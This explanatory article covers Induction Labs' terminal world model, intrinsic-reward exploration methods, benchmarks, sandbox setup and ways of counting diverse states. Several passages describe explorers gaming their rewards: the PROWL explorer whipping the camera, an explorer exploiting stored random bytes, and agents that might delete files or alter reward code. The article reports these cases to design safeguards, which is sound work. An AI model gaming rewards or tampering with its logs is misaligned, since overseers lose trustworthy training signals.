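# Induction Labs' terminal model trained on experience it discovered for itself

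## What Induction Labs reported, and what a terminal world model is

Intrinsic discovery is a method for having an AI model seek out its own training experience. The model tries things in a computer environment without a task set by people, and the record of what happened becomes training data. David Li, of the San Francisco company Induction Labs, applied the method to the terminal, the text window where a user types commands and sees their results. Li let a model choose what to explore there and then trained a model on the record of that exploration. The trained system is a world model, which means it predicts what the terminal will print in response to a command. It does not carry out tasks in the terminal.

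*David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), published on 30 November in the British edition of the International Business Times, reported that the exploration produced "up to five times more diverse states". A state is, roughly, a condition the computer can be in. The article also reported that Li trained a terminal world model on the results "without human-supervised data in that stage", and that the trained model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal test, which the article's tags name as AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in July as the company's new flagship.

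The phrase "up to" means that fivefold is the best case, and the typical figure may be well below it. "In that stage" limits the claim about human data to one part of the training, and language models ordinarily learn from a vast amount of human writing before any such stage begins. Induction Labs does not appear to have published a technical account, and the scores, the size of the model, the rule that guided its exploration and the baseline used for the fivefold figure are not public.

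### One short session in a terminal

Terminals are decades old, and they suit today's AI systems well. When Terminal-Bench's developers launched their test of AI in the terminal, they explained that these systems rely on language models, which perform best on text. Everything that goes into a terminal is text, and so is nearly everything that comes out.

Suppose someone wants to keep a shopping list in a folder of its own. Three commands will do it.

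```
root@box:/work# mkdir notes
root@box:/work# echo "buy milk" > notes/list.txt
root@box:/work# ls -l notes
total 4
-rw-r--r-- 1 root root 9 Nov 30 10:15 list.txt
root@box:/work#
```

The text ending in `#` is the prompt, which the computer prints when it is ready for a command. `mkdir` makes a folder, `echo` with the `>` sign writes words into a new file, and `ls -l` lists what the folder contains. The first two commands print nothing, and the prompt comes back. The listing includes the file's permissions (who may read or change it), its owner, its size of nine bytes (eight characters and an invisible end-of-line mark), the time of its last change and its name.

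The state of the machine is everything about it that affects what the next command will do, such as its files, settings and running programs. Here, `mkdir` and `echo` both changed the state without printing anything. Running `mkdir notes` a second time would therefore produce different output, an error saying that the folder already exists. Some of the state may never appear on the screen. The permissions `-rw-r--r--` follow from a default setting that nobody in this session looked up, and the time comes from the machine's clock.

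A transition is one recorded step, consisting of what came before, the command, and what the terminal returned. The shopping-list session contains three transitions, which in sequence form a trajectory. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a family of world models covering terminals and six other environments. The team stores each step as an action paired with an observation. If an AI system typed the commands, the team removes the reasoning the system produced between them.

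### Acting in a terminal and predicting it

An agent is a model that acts in an environment step by step and sees the result of each action. An agent with the shopping list as its goal has to write the commands, while a world model receives the commands and has to predict their output.

| Command | What the agent must do | What the world model must do |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir notes` | Work out that the list needs a folder, and type something that makes one | Predict that nothing prints and the prompt returns, unless a folder of that name already exists |
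| `echo "buy milk" > notes/list.txt` | Choose a file name and the contents, and put the file in the right place | Predict silence again, and keep track of the fact that a nine-byte file now exists |
| `ls -l notes` | Decide to check the work, read the listing, and stop | Predict both lines: name and size from the earlier commands, owner from the prompt, permissions and time by an informed guess |

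*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, a paper from October 2026, gives the world model's target an exact form. Write $s_t$ for the state of the machine at step $t$, $a_t$ for the command, and $o_{t+1}$ for the output that follows. The real machine first moves to a new state $s'$, with probabilities $\mathcal{T}$ that depend on the old state and the command. It then shows something on the screen, with probabilities $\Omega$ that depend on the new state. The chance of seeing a particular output adds up over every state the machine might have moved to, as *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) sets out:

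$$\mathcal{P}(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s_t, a_t) \times \Omega(o_{t+1} \mid s')$$

`mkdir notes` changes the state but prints nothing, so the part that matters is $\mathcal{T}$. For `ls -l notes` it is $\Omega$, since listing a folder changes nothing of consequence. Most simple commands have one outcome with nearly all the probability. Chance matters more when the result depends on clocks, networks or other programs. A world model is meant to match $\mathcal{P}$ without running the command.

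What makes this hard is that the model never sees $s_t$. A sample machine in *Qwen-AgentWorld* has a 64-gigabyte disk with 41 gigabytes free, which leaves 23 gigabytes of files that could bear on the next command, far more than anyone could paste into a prompt. The language model has to work from text instead:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

Here $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted output, $f_\theta$ is the model, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The model's input is $c$, a set of opening instructions, along with all the outputs so far and all the commands up to and including the current one. For the sample machine, *Qwen-AgentWorld* puts into $c$ the operating system, the versions of the main software packages, the memory, the free disk space and the folder in which the session starts. From the shopping-list history, a model can work out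 that `list.txt` holds nine bytes, but it has no information about a file that someone left in another folder last week until a command reveals it. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* identifies this as a weakness of giving a model a fixed description of the state, which may leave out the fact that decides the outcome while including many that don't affect it.

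Predicting a real session also takes more than bookkeeping, and can come close to simulating the program being run. In the Qwen Team's format, an action consists of keystrokes and a waiting time, so the model has to judge how far a program will have got when the time is up. In one sample session, which downloads a software project, the screen after the first action shows only that the copying has started. The second action types nothing and waits three seconds, and the correct prediction is a run of progress messages, one of which reports 32,841 objects received, followed by the prompt. In another example, from the neighbouring domain of software engineering, an agent runs a Python script, and the world model has to reason through the sizes of the script's arrays to foresee that it will run out of memory.

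### Why a world model can learn without a task

The same trajectory can train either kind of model. A model learns to act by filling in hidden commands, and to predict by filling in hidden outputs. The two tasks are scored very differently.

An agent can make a shopping list in more than one way. A text editor would have worked as well as `echo`, and so would a different folder name. To train an agent beyond imitation, someone has to set a goal and provide a way to check whether the agent reached it. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. An agent might attempt the shopping list a thousand times. After each attempt, a small program would look for the right words in the right file, and training would then make the successful sequences of commands more likely.

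A world model needs no such goal. Whatever the command, the computer's actual response is the answer key, and the computer supplies it free of charge every time. Mistakes are useful too. If a model misspells `mkdir` and the terminal replies that it cannot find the command, the agent has wasted a step, but the reply is a perfectly good fact about how terminals behave. (Reinforcement learning can train world models as well. The score then reflects how faithful the prediction is, and the Qwen Team uses it in this way for the last of three training stages.)

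This is why self-discovered experience, the transitions that come from a model's own choice of what to try, suits world models more naturally than agents. It is still not the usual source of training data. The Qwen Team produced the largest part of its controlled data by generating tasks automatically and having AI agents carry them out. Each session therefore had a purpose, even when no person had written the task, whereas the sessions in Li's experiment had none.

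### A win at prediction

IBTimes UK calls Li's trained system a terminal world model, and the test named in the article's tags, judging by its name, belongs to AgentWorldBench, the Qwen Team's benchmark for world models. Both suggest that the models were compared on prediction. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a paper on building simulated environments, describes the benchmark's official format. The model receives a description of the environment, the whole trajectory so far and the current action, and it predicts the next observation. It doesn't choose commands or have a task to complete. In terms of the shopping list example, Li's model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting what `ls -l notes` would print. The result doesn't show which model would be better at making the list.

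The test was also held out, meaning its items were not in the training data, so the model had to work out the answers rather than recall them. A model trained on the shopping-list session could reproduce the listing from memory, including the time, 10:15, and appear to understand file systems.

Tests of acting work differently. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill et al., 2026) gives agents 89 tasks in version 2.0, each with its own environment, a human-written solution, and automatic checks on the agent's work. An agent could pass with only a rough idea of what each command would print, provided it read the real output after each command and corrected its mistakes. A world model has to predict each step's output without seeing the real one.

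The two skills are related. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites a proof by Richens and colleagues (2025) that any agent able to generalise across a sufficiently broad range of tasks must have learned a world model. The proof does not show that any system with a world model can act well. A model could predict the output of every command in the manual and still be poor at choosing which one to type next, so a high score on AgentWorldBench does not by itself show that a system is a good agent.

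### Induction Labs and the data behind Photon-1

The experiment is something of a departure for Induction Labs, a company backed by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. On its 2025 homepage, the company described itself as a maker of computer-use models, which operate a computer on a person's behalf. It criticized the best computer-use systems for taking up to tens of seconds per action and set a target of less than one second. Its team had previously built reinforcement-learning infrastructure and worked on the Command models at the AI company Cohere.

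In August 2026 Induction Labs announced Photon-1, whose training data came from people. According to a MarkTechPost article that gmagazine reposted, Photon-1 has 106 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). About 5 billion are active at a time, because the model routes each piece of input through only a few of its many sub-networks. The company filtered an index of 2 billion publicly available videos down to roughly 2 million recordings of computer screens. At one frame per second, the recordings contained 575 million frames, or about 18 years of video.

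Photon-1 also began as a predictor. It learned from this footage by predicting the next compressed frame, about 2.2 kilobytes in size, with no labels to show what the person at the computer had clicked or typed. The next frame depends on both what the computer does and what the person decides to do, so Photon-1 had to predict both. Induction Labs calls the result an implicit policy, because in learning to predict the screen, the model also learns some of what people are trying to do. A terminal world model is given the command, so it only has to predict the computer's response.

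Because the videos did not record actions, the company then had to teach Photon-1 to issue them. It trained the model on fewer than 35,000 computer-use trajectories, then used reinforcement learning on live virtual machines, where programs checked whether the model had succeeded. Induction Labs reported that the finished system beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the company's own computer-use test, which it has not released. Terminal data has no missing actions to make up for, because it records each exact command with the output it produced.

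The larger contrast is in who chose the actions. Every frame in those 18 years exists because somebody used a program and thought the recording worth publishing. Such footage probably covers common tasks well and odd failures badly, and the supply is finite. A model exploring a terminal can keep generating transitions for as long as someone pays for the computers, including transitions that no person would think to demonstrate. But people's choices also kept the data close to things worth knowing. A model that only typed `ls` could collect a million accurate transitions and learn almost nothing from them.

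## Letting a model choose what to explore

Without a task, training needs another way to favor trying a new command over repeating `ls`. Researchers usually use an intrinsic reward, a training signal based on how new or surprising something is to the model, or how much the model learns from it, rather than on success at a set task.

The usual setup has an explorer, which types the commands, and a predictor, which is the world model in training and assigns a probability to every output the terminal might return. Once the real output arrives, a formula scores the step based on the predictor's performance, and reinforcement learning makes the explorer more likely to type commands that score well. The predictor meanwhile trains on the new transitions, so a command that scores well in the first hour may score nothing by the tenth. One language model can do both jobs, or the explorer can be a much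 smaller network.

Li's formula, if there was one, is not public. IBTimes UK lists "reinforcement learning" among its article's keywords. That fits an explorer trained on an intrinsic reward, but a keyword is weak evidence, and this one would fit other set-ups too. The methods below are the published options, but nothing links Li's experiment to any one of them.

### Four ways to score a step

Write $h_t$ for everything on record before the command at step $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the predictor's probabilities. Surprise measures how little probability the predictor gave to the output that arrived:

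$$r_{\text{surprise}} = -\log_2 p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave the output, measured in bits. An output with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10. Measuring surprise takes little extra computation, because a language model has to compute the same quantity to train on the step. But a high score can mean either that the predictor has something to learn or that nobody could have predicted the output. Surprise also adds up over the whole output, so a command that prints ten thousand lines can score higher than a short, instructive error message.

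Novelty ignores the predictor and counts visits. A common form is

$$r_{\text{novelty}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(\phi(s_{t+1}))}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the explorer has reached a state and $\phi$ is a rule for deciding which states count as the same. The first visit scores 1 and the hundredth scores 0.1. In a terminal nearly everything depends on $\phi$. The full state includes the clock, so no two states ever match and every step earns full marks. If $\phi$ compares only file names, the explorer can create `a1`, `a2`, `a3` and so on for ever. Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, raise a further objection: an agent can assess a state's novelty only after visiting it.

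Disagreement uses several predictors, $p_1$ to $p_K$, and scores a command by how far their forecasts differ:

$$r_{\text{disagree}} = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

$H$ is entropy, the expected surprise under a forecast. If one of two predictors is certain that a command will succeed and the other is certain that it will fail in a particular way, the score is 1 bit. If both assign the same probabilities to the outcomes, the score is zero, however uncertain they are. An experimenter can compute the score before running any command. However, keeping several large models is expensive. Copies of one language model also tend to share mistakes, and the score is zero when they all make the same wrong forecast. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) lists Plan2Explore and Ready Policy One, both from 2020, as earlier systems that collected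 data in this way.

Learning progress compares the predictor before and after it trains on the new experience. With $\theta$ for the old parameters and $\theta'$ for the new ones:

$$r_{\text{progress}} = \log_2 p_{\theta'}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) - \log_2 p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Learning progress is the number of bits by which a model's prediction loss falls after a training update. It is one practical stand-in for information gain, which measures how far an observation shifts a set of beliefs. Of the available scores, it comes closest to what a world model's trainer wants, but it is hard to measure because one update usually changes any single prediction very little, which leaves the score small and noisy.

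An agent can explore to gain control over its surroundings rather than to predict them better. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares this drive, called empowerment, with novelty and information gain. Empowerment suits an agent better than it suits a terminal predictor, which must also predict things that no command controls.

### Random bytes and a merge conflict

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an explorer can choose among three commands.

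```
head -c 16 /dev/urandom | xxd -p
ls notes
git merge oat-milk
```

The command on the top line prints 16 random bytes as 32 characters. `ls notes` lists a folder whose contents the predictor can already predict. `git merge` combines two versions of a project. Here one version of the shopping list has soy milk and the other has oat milk on the same line, so the merge fails and the program prints a conflict report.

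| Command | Cost before training | Cost after training | Surprise reward | Learning-progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 128 bits | 128 bits | 128 | 0 |
| Known folder | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| Conflicting merge | 40 bits | 12 bits | 40 | 28 |

Each byte holds 8 random bits, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of 128 bits on the 16 bytes every time. Under a surprise reward, the random bytes score more than three times as much as the merge, and the explorer learns to print them repeatedly. Under a learning-progress reward, only the merge scores, because the predictor has learned the wording and layout of a conflict report, which lowered its loss by 28 bits. When further training stops lowering the remaining 12 bits, merging earns no more reward and the explorer has to try other commands.

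The "after" column has to come from a fresh run, with new random bytes and preferably a different pair of conflicting files. A large model can memorise a particular 32-character string by training on it. If the experimenter then tests it on that same string, its loss may fall from 128 bits to almost zero, and it will appear to have learned more from the random bytes than from the merge.

### The agent in front of the static

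The problem with random output predates language-model agents. In *World Discovery Models* (2019), Azar, Piot and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for prediction error and finds a television showing static. It can't improve its predictions of the static, so it keeps collecting the reward and never leaves. They trace the argument to 2007 work by Oudeyer and colleagues.

Azar and colleagues tested this with an agent that moved around five rooms on a small grid and saw only the five-by-five patch of cells around it. One room held an object that stayed still during an episode, and another held an object that jumped to a random cell at every step. In an episode of 400 steps, an agent trained on prediction error had the random object in view for an average of 158 steps and the still one for 0.1. For an agent acting at random, the averages were 25 and 14.

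Their remedy, called NDIGO, asks how much the latest observation helps with predicting a later one:

$$r_{\text{NDIGO}} = L(o_{t+H}, \hat{p}_{t+H \mid t-1}) - L(o_{t+H}, \hat{p}_{t+H \mid t})$$

$L$ is the prediction loss, or surprise, and $H$ is the number of steps ahead. The predictor forecasts the same future observation twice, once without the observation at time $t$ and once with it. With static, both losses are large and cancel out. In a terminal, reading a program's settings file would earn a reward because the file helps predict what the program prints later. With $H = 4$, the NDIGO agent had the still object in view for 300 steps and the random object for 1.4.

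The choice of $H$ matters a good deal. When Azar and colleagues replaced the jumping object with one that drifted one cell at a time, the agent looking one step ahead watched it for 356 of the 400 steps, because the object's current position helps predict its next one. Looking four steps ahead fixed this. In a maze of six rooms, though, agents with horizons of one and two steps reached the last room in 68% and 82% of episodes, respectively, while those with horizons of five and ten never reached it.

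Terminals can store data, which creates a problem that the grid did not have. An explorer could save 16 random bytes in a file and print the file twice. Seeing the first printout reduces the number of bits needed to predict the second from 128 to nearly zero, so NDIGO's formula would give the first printout a reward of about 128 bits. The explorer would have gained information about that machine but none about terminals in general. For training a general world model, it is safer to measure progress on a fresh machine.

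### Where surprise beat learning progress

Learning progress did much worse than the other reward in the published experiment closest to a terminal, although it looks like the better reward in theory. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tested both rewards in a text game whose commands include picking up water and releasing it on a carrot seed. Seeds need water to grow, small animals need one grown plant, and large animals need two. The predictor was Phi-3-mini, a small language model whose parameters stayed fixed. A second copy of the model wrote rules about how the game works, and the predictor received those rules in its prompt.

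The explorer was a tiny network with two layers of 64 units. In each of 400 rounds, it trained on 3,600 transitions and supplied the last 150 as evidence for new rules. Levy and colleagues scored the predictor on a hidden set of transitions throughout training. A score of 0 means no better than having no rules, and 1 means perfect from the start.

| Exploration reward | Growing a plant | Growing a large animal |
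|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress, step by step | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Learning progress, averaged by type of event | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| None (random actions) | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Rewarding step-by-step progress failed because the predictor seldom changed. It could improve only when the system accepted a new set of rules, which happened for around 20% of proposals early on and about 2% later. In most rounds the predictor's scores before and after were identical, so the reward was zero, and the explorer began wandering from object to object. Averaging progress over six kinds of event made the reward steadier, but people had defined those kinds, and the advantage over random actions was smaller than the spread between the eight runs.

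Surprise worked in the game because the most instructive events also took the most bits to encode. The game has no noise, and its complicated events take more words to describe. Levy and colleagues warn that this pattern is unlikely to hold in more complex environments. It may not hold in terminals, where the longest outputs are often file listings and progress bars that teach a model little.

A predictor that updates its parameters continuously would give a steadier progress signal than WorldLLM's. But when Azar and colleagues tried a reward of this kind, comparing the current predictor with a slightly older copy, it did little better than random. The agent had the still object in view for 27 steps, compared with 14 for a random agent. For a terminal, the most promising compromise is probably to average progress over families of commands, such as all merges or all package installations.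 This would still protect against noise and make the signal steadier, but someone would have to decide what the families are.

Another option is to reward expected surprise, which can be calculated without a real outcome. The AutoExplore agent of Savov and colleagues plays old platform video games and is rewarded for the entropy of a world model's predictions. They began with a model trained on 10,000 episodes of random play from 200 games. To score a moment, they give the model two earlier frames, have it predict the next three, and measure its uncertainty about each piece of the last one. Most pieces show static scenery, so the reward averages only the most uncertain quarter. Averaging this way would also help in a terminal, where much of a typical output is boilerplate.

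Fine-tuning on what the agent collected improved picture quality by up to 7.4 decibels of PSNR, a measure of how closely a predicted image matches the real one. A related measure of how well the model responds to the controls rose by up to 1.4. Both gains are relative to pretraining on random play, so some of the improvement may come from extra training in the particular game. Exploring by entropy also still favors random bytes, whose entropy is 128 bits. And it misses confident mistakes, because a predictor that is sure of the wrong answer has low entropy and attracts no exploration.

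### Keeping the explorer near sensible behaviour

Confident mistakes are exactly what PROWL-1 looks for. Odyssey, a company that develops world models, built it to improve a model that generates Minecraft video, and Hawke (2026), in *Introducing PROWL-1*, describes an agent that earns rewards for exposing breakdowns in geometry, motion and response to the controls. The agent plays the real game, the world model predicts the same stretch of play from the same actions, and the gap between the two becomes the score of the trajectory $\tau$:

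$$\text{score}(\tau) = z(\ell_{\text{regret}}) + \lambda\, z(\ell_{\text{AFS}}) + \Delta \ell_{\text{regret}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{regret}}$ is the error in a compressed version of the picture, $\ell_{\text{AFS}}$ is the error in how things move across the screen, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on motion. The function $z$ rescales each error against the other trajectories in a store of past failures. The final term is the change in a trajectory's error since its last scoring, so a failure that the model has overcome loses priority. (A learning-progress reward has the opposite sign and favours whatever is improving.)

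Nothing in that score rules out errors that teach the model nothing. The protection comes from a penalty. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}(\tau)\big] - c_{\text{KL}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the explorer's pattern of choices and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that of VPT, a model that had learned Minecraft from videos of play. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and $c_{\text{KL}}$ sets the price of departing.

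With the penalty set to 0.5, the explorer learned to keep the world model's errors high by whipping the camera around. Late in training, the camera sped up to about twice its speed in the other runs, and the explorer learned none of the useful new behaviour. It did better at 1.0 and 1.5. Across the runs, Güzel and colleagues counted 27 combinations of actions that appeared in neither the human recordings nor the play of an unmodified VPT. Hawke gives the example of a 180-degree pivot and dash, which the original world model could not predict past the middle of the turn.

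The gains are real but modest. As an unusually good control, Güzel and colleagues gave another copy of the world model the same amount of extra training on play by the unmodified VPT. On failures that other explorers had found, the picture error fell from 0.826 to 0.727 with extra training alone and to 0.685 with the failure-seeking explorer, so about 70% of the improvement came from training longer. On three Minecraft tasks outside the original training data, the corresponding errors for a different PROWL setting were 0.651, 0.645 and 0.629. Each setting had only one run.

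A terminal explorer could use a similar penalty, with a language model that types ordinary commands as the reference. The penalty would then be high for printing random bytes a thousand times in a row. The explorer would still choose for itself, but with less independence, because the penalty would keep it close to habits the reference learned from people.

### Exploring on instruction

An experimenter might not need an intrinsic reward and could simply ask a capable model to explore. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Look Before You Leap*, using three text environments: a household, a simulated science laboratory and a crafting game. They gave the models no task and told them to gather as much useful information as possible in up to 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the places, objects and possible actions on a prepared checklist, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and the much smaller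 Qwen3-4B found 28.5%.

Training on tasks made the small models worse explorers. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell to 18.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a similarly trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped after an average of 7 to 12 of its 100 available steps. Also rewarding coverage reversed the damage. Claude Opus 4.5 was already an older model by the time of Li's experiment, so instruction alone is a plausible way to get a current model to explore a terminal. But a computer has no finite checklist of things to explore, unlike a household in a text game. An instructed model will probably try what it already rates as interesting, which may not be what the predictor gets wrong.

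"Reward-free" can also describe only the last stage of a process. In work by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, an agent explores a website before anyone gives it a question, and writes notes for later use. It receives no reward while doing so. During training, however, each set of notes $\mathcal{K}$ earned

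$$R(\mathcal{K}) = \text{Success}(\mathcal{T} \mid \mathcal{K}) - \text{Success}(\mathcal{T} \mid \varnothing)$$

which is the success rate on a set of questions $\mathcal{T}$ with the notes, minus the success rate without them. The training set had 600 questions with known answers, about 20 websites. The agent first imitated explorations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then trained on the best of its own. Before it set out, a separate program had ranked the site's pages by their links and sorted them into groups.

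Training made the agent's notes useful. On the WebWalker questions, the language model Qwen3-30B answered 22.04% correctly with no notes and 40.91% with notes from its trained version. Notes that the untrained model wrote under the same instructions lowered the score to 19.50%. Zhang and colleagues' agent therefore learned how to explore from tasks with known answers, even though it later explored without a task. An explorer rewarded for a predictor's errors does not need such answers, though its underlying language model may already have had plenty of task training.

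### Setting up the machine

The starting image is the copy of a disk from which each session begins, with its operating system, programs and files. It limits what the explorer can find. If git is missing, there are no merge conflicts to find, and on a bare system a large share of commands produce the same "command not found". A better set of images would offer different software, projects with some history, a database with rows in it and a few services that are running or have failed. Names and contents should vary between sessions so that the predictor can't memorise one disk. Azar and colleagues moved their objects at the start of every episode for the same reason. These choices depend on human judgement, since whoever builds the images decides what there is to discover.

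Resets return the machine to a known condition. Frequent resets keep it healthy but stop the explorer from getting far from the start. Producing a merge conflict from an empty folder takes about ten commands: create the project, save a version, make a branch, edit and save on both sides, then merge. An explorer that restarts every five steps will never reach one. A reasonable default is to reset after a fixed number of steps, or earlier if a health check fails. The experimenter can also save a snapshot just before a promising step and start later sessions from it, which helps with the repeat runs that learning progress requires.

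Published step limits are in the hundreds. Ye and colleagues allowed 100 steps, and Azar and colleagues allowed 400. Zhang and colleagues allowed 500 steps or 12 hours for exploring, and 100 steps or one hour for answering a question. Very short explorations can do harm. Ye and colleagues found that notes from a 10-step exploration made a second agent worse at its task. Long explorations take up a lot of the model's memory. The example explorations that Zhang and colleagues used averaged 375 steps of about 3,300 tokens (short pieces of text) each, or about 1.2 million tokens in all. Terminal outputs are usually shorter than web pages, but the history still grows with every step. Each command also needs its own time limit, because `cat` without a file name waits for input indefinitely.

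Isolation matters more here than in ordinary agent testing, because rewarding unusual results encourages commands that a careful user would avoid. The explorer may delete system files, fill the disk or scan for other computers. Terminal-Bench's developers assumed that agents were too unreliable to run outside a sandbox, so their software starts each test in Docker containers and logs the agent's actions. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a disposable virtual machine is a stronger barrier. The virtual machine should have no internet access, no passwords or keys, and no folders shared with the host, and it should limit memory, disk space and the number of running programs. The logs and the reward code should be kept outside it, where the explorer can't alter them.

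Without network access, every download fails in the same way, and the predictor learns that downloads fail. Hosting a copy of the common software repositories inside the sealed network restores realistic behaviour, at least for installations.

### How failures show in the logs

For each step, a useful log records the command, the output, the time taken, the predictor's loss before and after training, and a hash of the files on disk. Four common failures each look different in this log.

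| Failure | What the log shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-seeking | One family of commands keeps a high cost through many rounds of training | Reward progress or disagreement, or exclude the source of randomness |
| Loops | The same command or short cycle repeats while the disk fingerprint stays the same | End the session early and give repeats no reward |
| Trivial variation | Commands differ only in names or numbers, with high novelty and almost no learning progress | Treat such states as the same when counting visits |
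| A broken machine | Commands that worked at the start now fail, often with one identical error or a run of timeouts | Reset, and discard the steps after the break |

Noise is the easiest to confirm, because running the command again from the same snapshot gives a different output with the same high prediction loss. Checksums are harder to identify. `sha256sum` condenses a file into 64 characters that look random but are the same on every run, and a language model almost certainly can't work them out. Only a test on a new file reveals this, because the prediction loss then returns to about 256 bits.

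A rising reward does not show that exploration is going well. In the PROWL run that went wrong, the explorer's distance from the reference player grew and the camera moved fast, so Güzel and colleagues recommend checking both alongside the reward. Similar measures can be computed from a terminal log, such as the share of steps that use the ten most common commands, or the probability that an ordinary terminal model assigns to the explorer's choices.

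Ye and colleagues published loop rates for comparison, but their agents were pursuing goals, so the figures are only a rough guide to free exploration. In failed attempts at tasks, an agent with task training alone had a repeated-action rate of 63.4% and a loop rate of 16.0%. With exploration training, the rates were 24.9% and 7.7%. The task-trained agent often repeated an invalid action and never recovered from an error, while the other recovered in 20.1% of cases. Some repetition is legitimate, such as typing the same command several times to check whether a slow job has finished. A change in the output or disk fingerprint distinguishes this from a true loop.

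Deciding what to keep from a broken machine takes the most judgement, because errors are useful training data too, as Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues point out about failed runs in *ECHO*. The transition in which an explorer deletes a system library is worth keeping, and so are the next few, which record what stops working. Five hundred more copies of the same error would mainly teach the predictor that every command fails. The harness runs a harmless test command with a known answer every few steps, which pinpoints when the machine broke closely enough to decide where to cut.

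## Measuring whether the exploration found more varied experience

IBTimes UK reported that the exploration found "up to five times more diverse states". That figure depends on what counts as a state, when two states count as the same, which other explorer is used for comparison, and how many steps each explorer gets. Induction Labs does not appear to have published any of these choices, and each can change the figure a great deal.

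Take an illustrative case. Explorer A reaches 100 distinct states in 1,000 steps. Explorer B reaches 500 in the same number, a fivefold lead. But B has found `touch`, a command that updates a file's time without changing its contents, and many of its states differ like this:

```
-rw-r--r-- 1 root root 9 Nov 30 10:15 list.txt
-rw-r--r-- 1 root root 9 Nov 30 10:16 list.txt
```

If 400 of B's states match its other 100 in everything except a timestamp, B has really found 100 states, the same as A.

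### The best case, the baseline and the number of steps

Suppose an experimenter runs both explorers on five starting machines, and the new one finds 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 5 times as many states as the old one. The claim "up to five times" would be true, although the average is 2 and the median is 1.3.

The baseline matters as much. Random keystrokes in a terminal produce little except "command not found", so almost any explorer can beat them. Random exploration does better in text games that supply a list of valid actions. Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose it for two such games in *State2State*, arguing that a language model would drift towards states that resemble human tasks. A terminal has no such list, so someone would have to write one to give random exploration the same help.

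A language model with no instructions may be a weaker baseline than it sounds. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Changkun (2026) repeatedly gave Claude a clean computer and no goal, and Claude kept returning to the same theme. An explorer could score several times higher than that baseline on variety just by not repeating itself.

A fairer baseline is a model told to explore. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for creative, wide-ranging actions and adds "Avoid doing the same thing repeatedly". Another easy way to get variety is to use many models. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) picked the model for each trajectory at random from a pool of 12, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. A fivefold lead would be impressive over either of these baselines but would mean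 very little over random keystrokes.

Exploration methods are often run with unequal step budgets. The training data in *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) comes from 10,000 random steps and 200,000 curiosity-driven steps per starting point. That is a sensible way to build a dataset, but any difference in the number of distinct states the two methods reached would mostly reflect the twentyfold difference in steps.

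Even with equal steps, the ratio depends on when the count stops. Suppose a baseline finds 100 states in its first 200 steps and then loops, while the new explorer finds one new state every two steps. They tie at 200 steps, but the new explorer leads by five to one at 1,000 and by fifty to one at 10,000. Plotting distinct states against steps would show how the ratio changes, which a single multiple can't.

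Step counts can also leave out some of the compute a method uses. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) gave every method the same number of steps in the environment, but its own explorer also called GPT-4 to choose which earlier state to return to and which discoveries to keep. A comparison in the terminal should report compute as well as steps.

### Counting distinct states

The simplest measure takes four operations:

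1. After each command, record the working folder, the files and their contents, the running programs and the latest output.
2. Replace whatever changes on every run, such as times, process numbers and the random names of temporary files, with fixed placeholders.
3. Compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of the result.
4. Count the different hashes in each explorer's first 1,000 steps.

Most of the difficulty is in the second operation. If the program cleans too little, B keeps its 400 false discoveries, but cleaning too much merges states that differ. For example, replacing every number would make "0 tests failed" and "12 tests failed" the same state.

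A useful check from Lei and colleagues is to replay each exploration three times from the same start and keep only the observations that recur every time. In a terminal, the same replays would show which parts of an output are noise and need a placeholder. Their other filters suit a predictor less well. For example, one removes error messages because the researchers wanted targets for an agent to reach, but a terminal predictor needs those messages.

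Counting unique commands is easier than counting unique states, but less informative. *DPEPO* (2026) uses the share of unique actions as one measure of an agent's exploration. In a terminal, a thousand different misspellings of `mkdir` would get a perfect score on this measure, even though they all produce the same kind of reply. Counting states has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since trivially renaming a folder still counts as reaching a new state.

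### Grouping similar outputs

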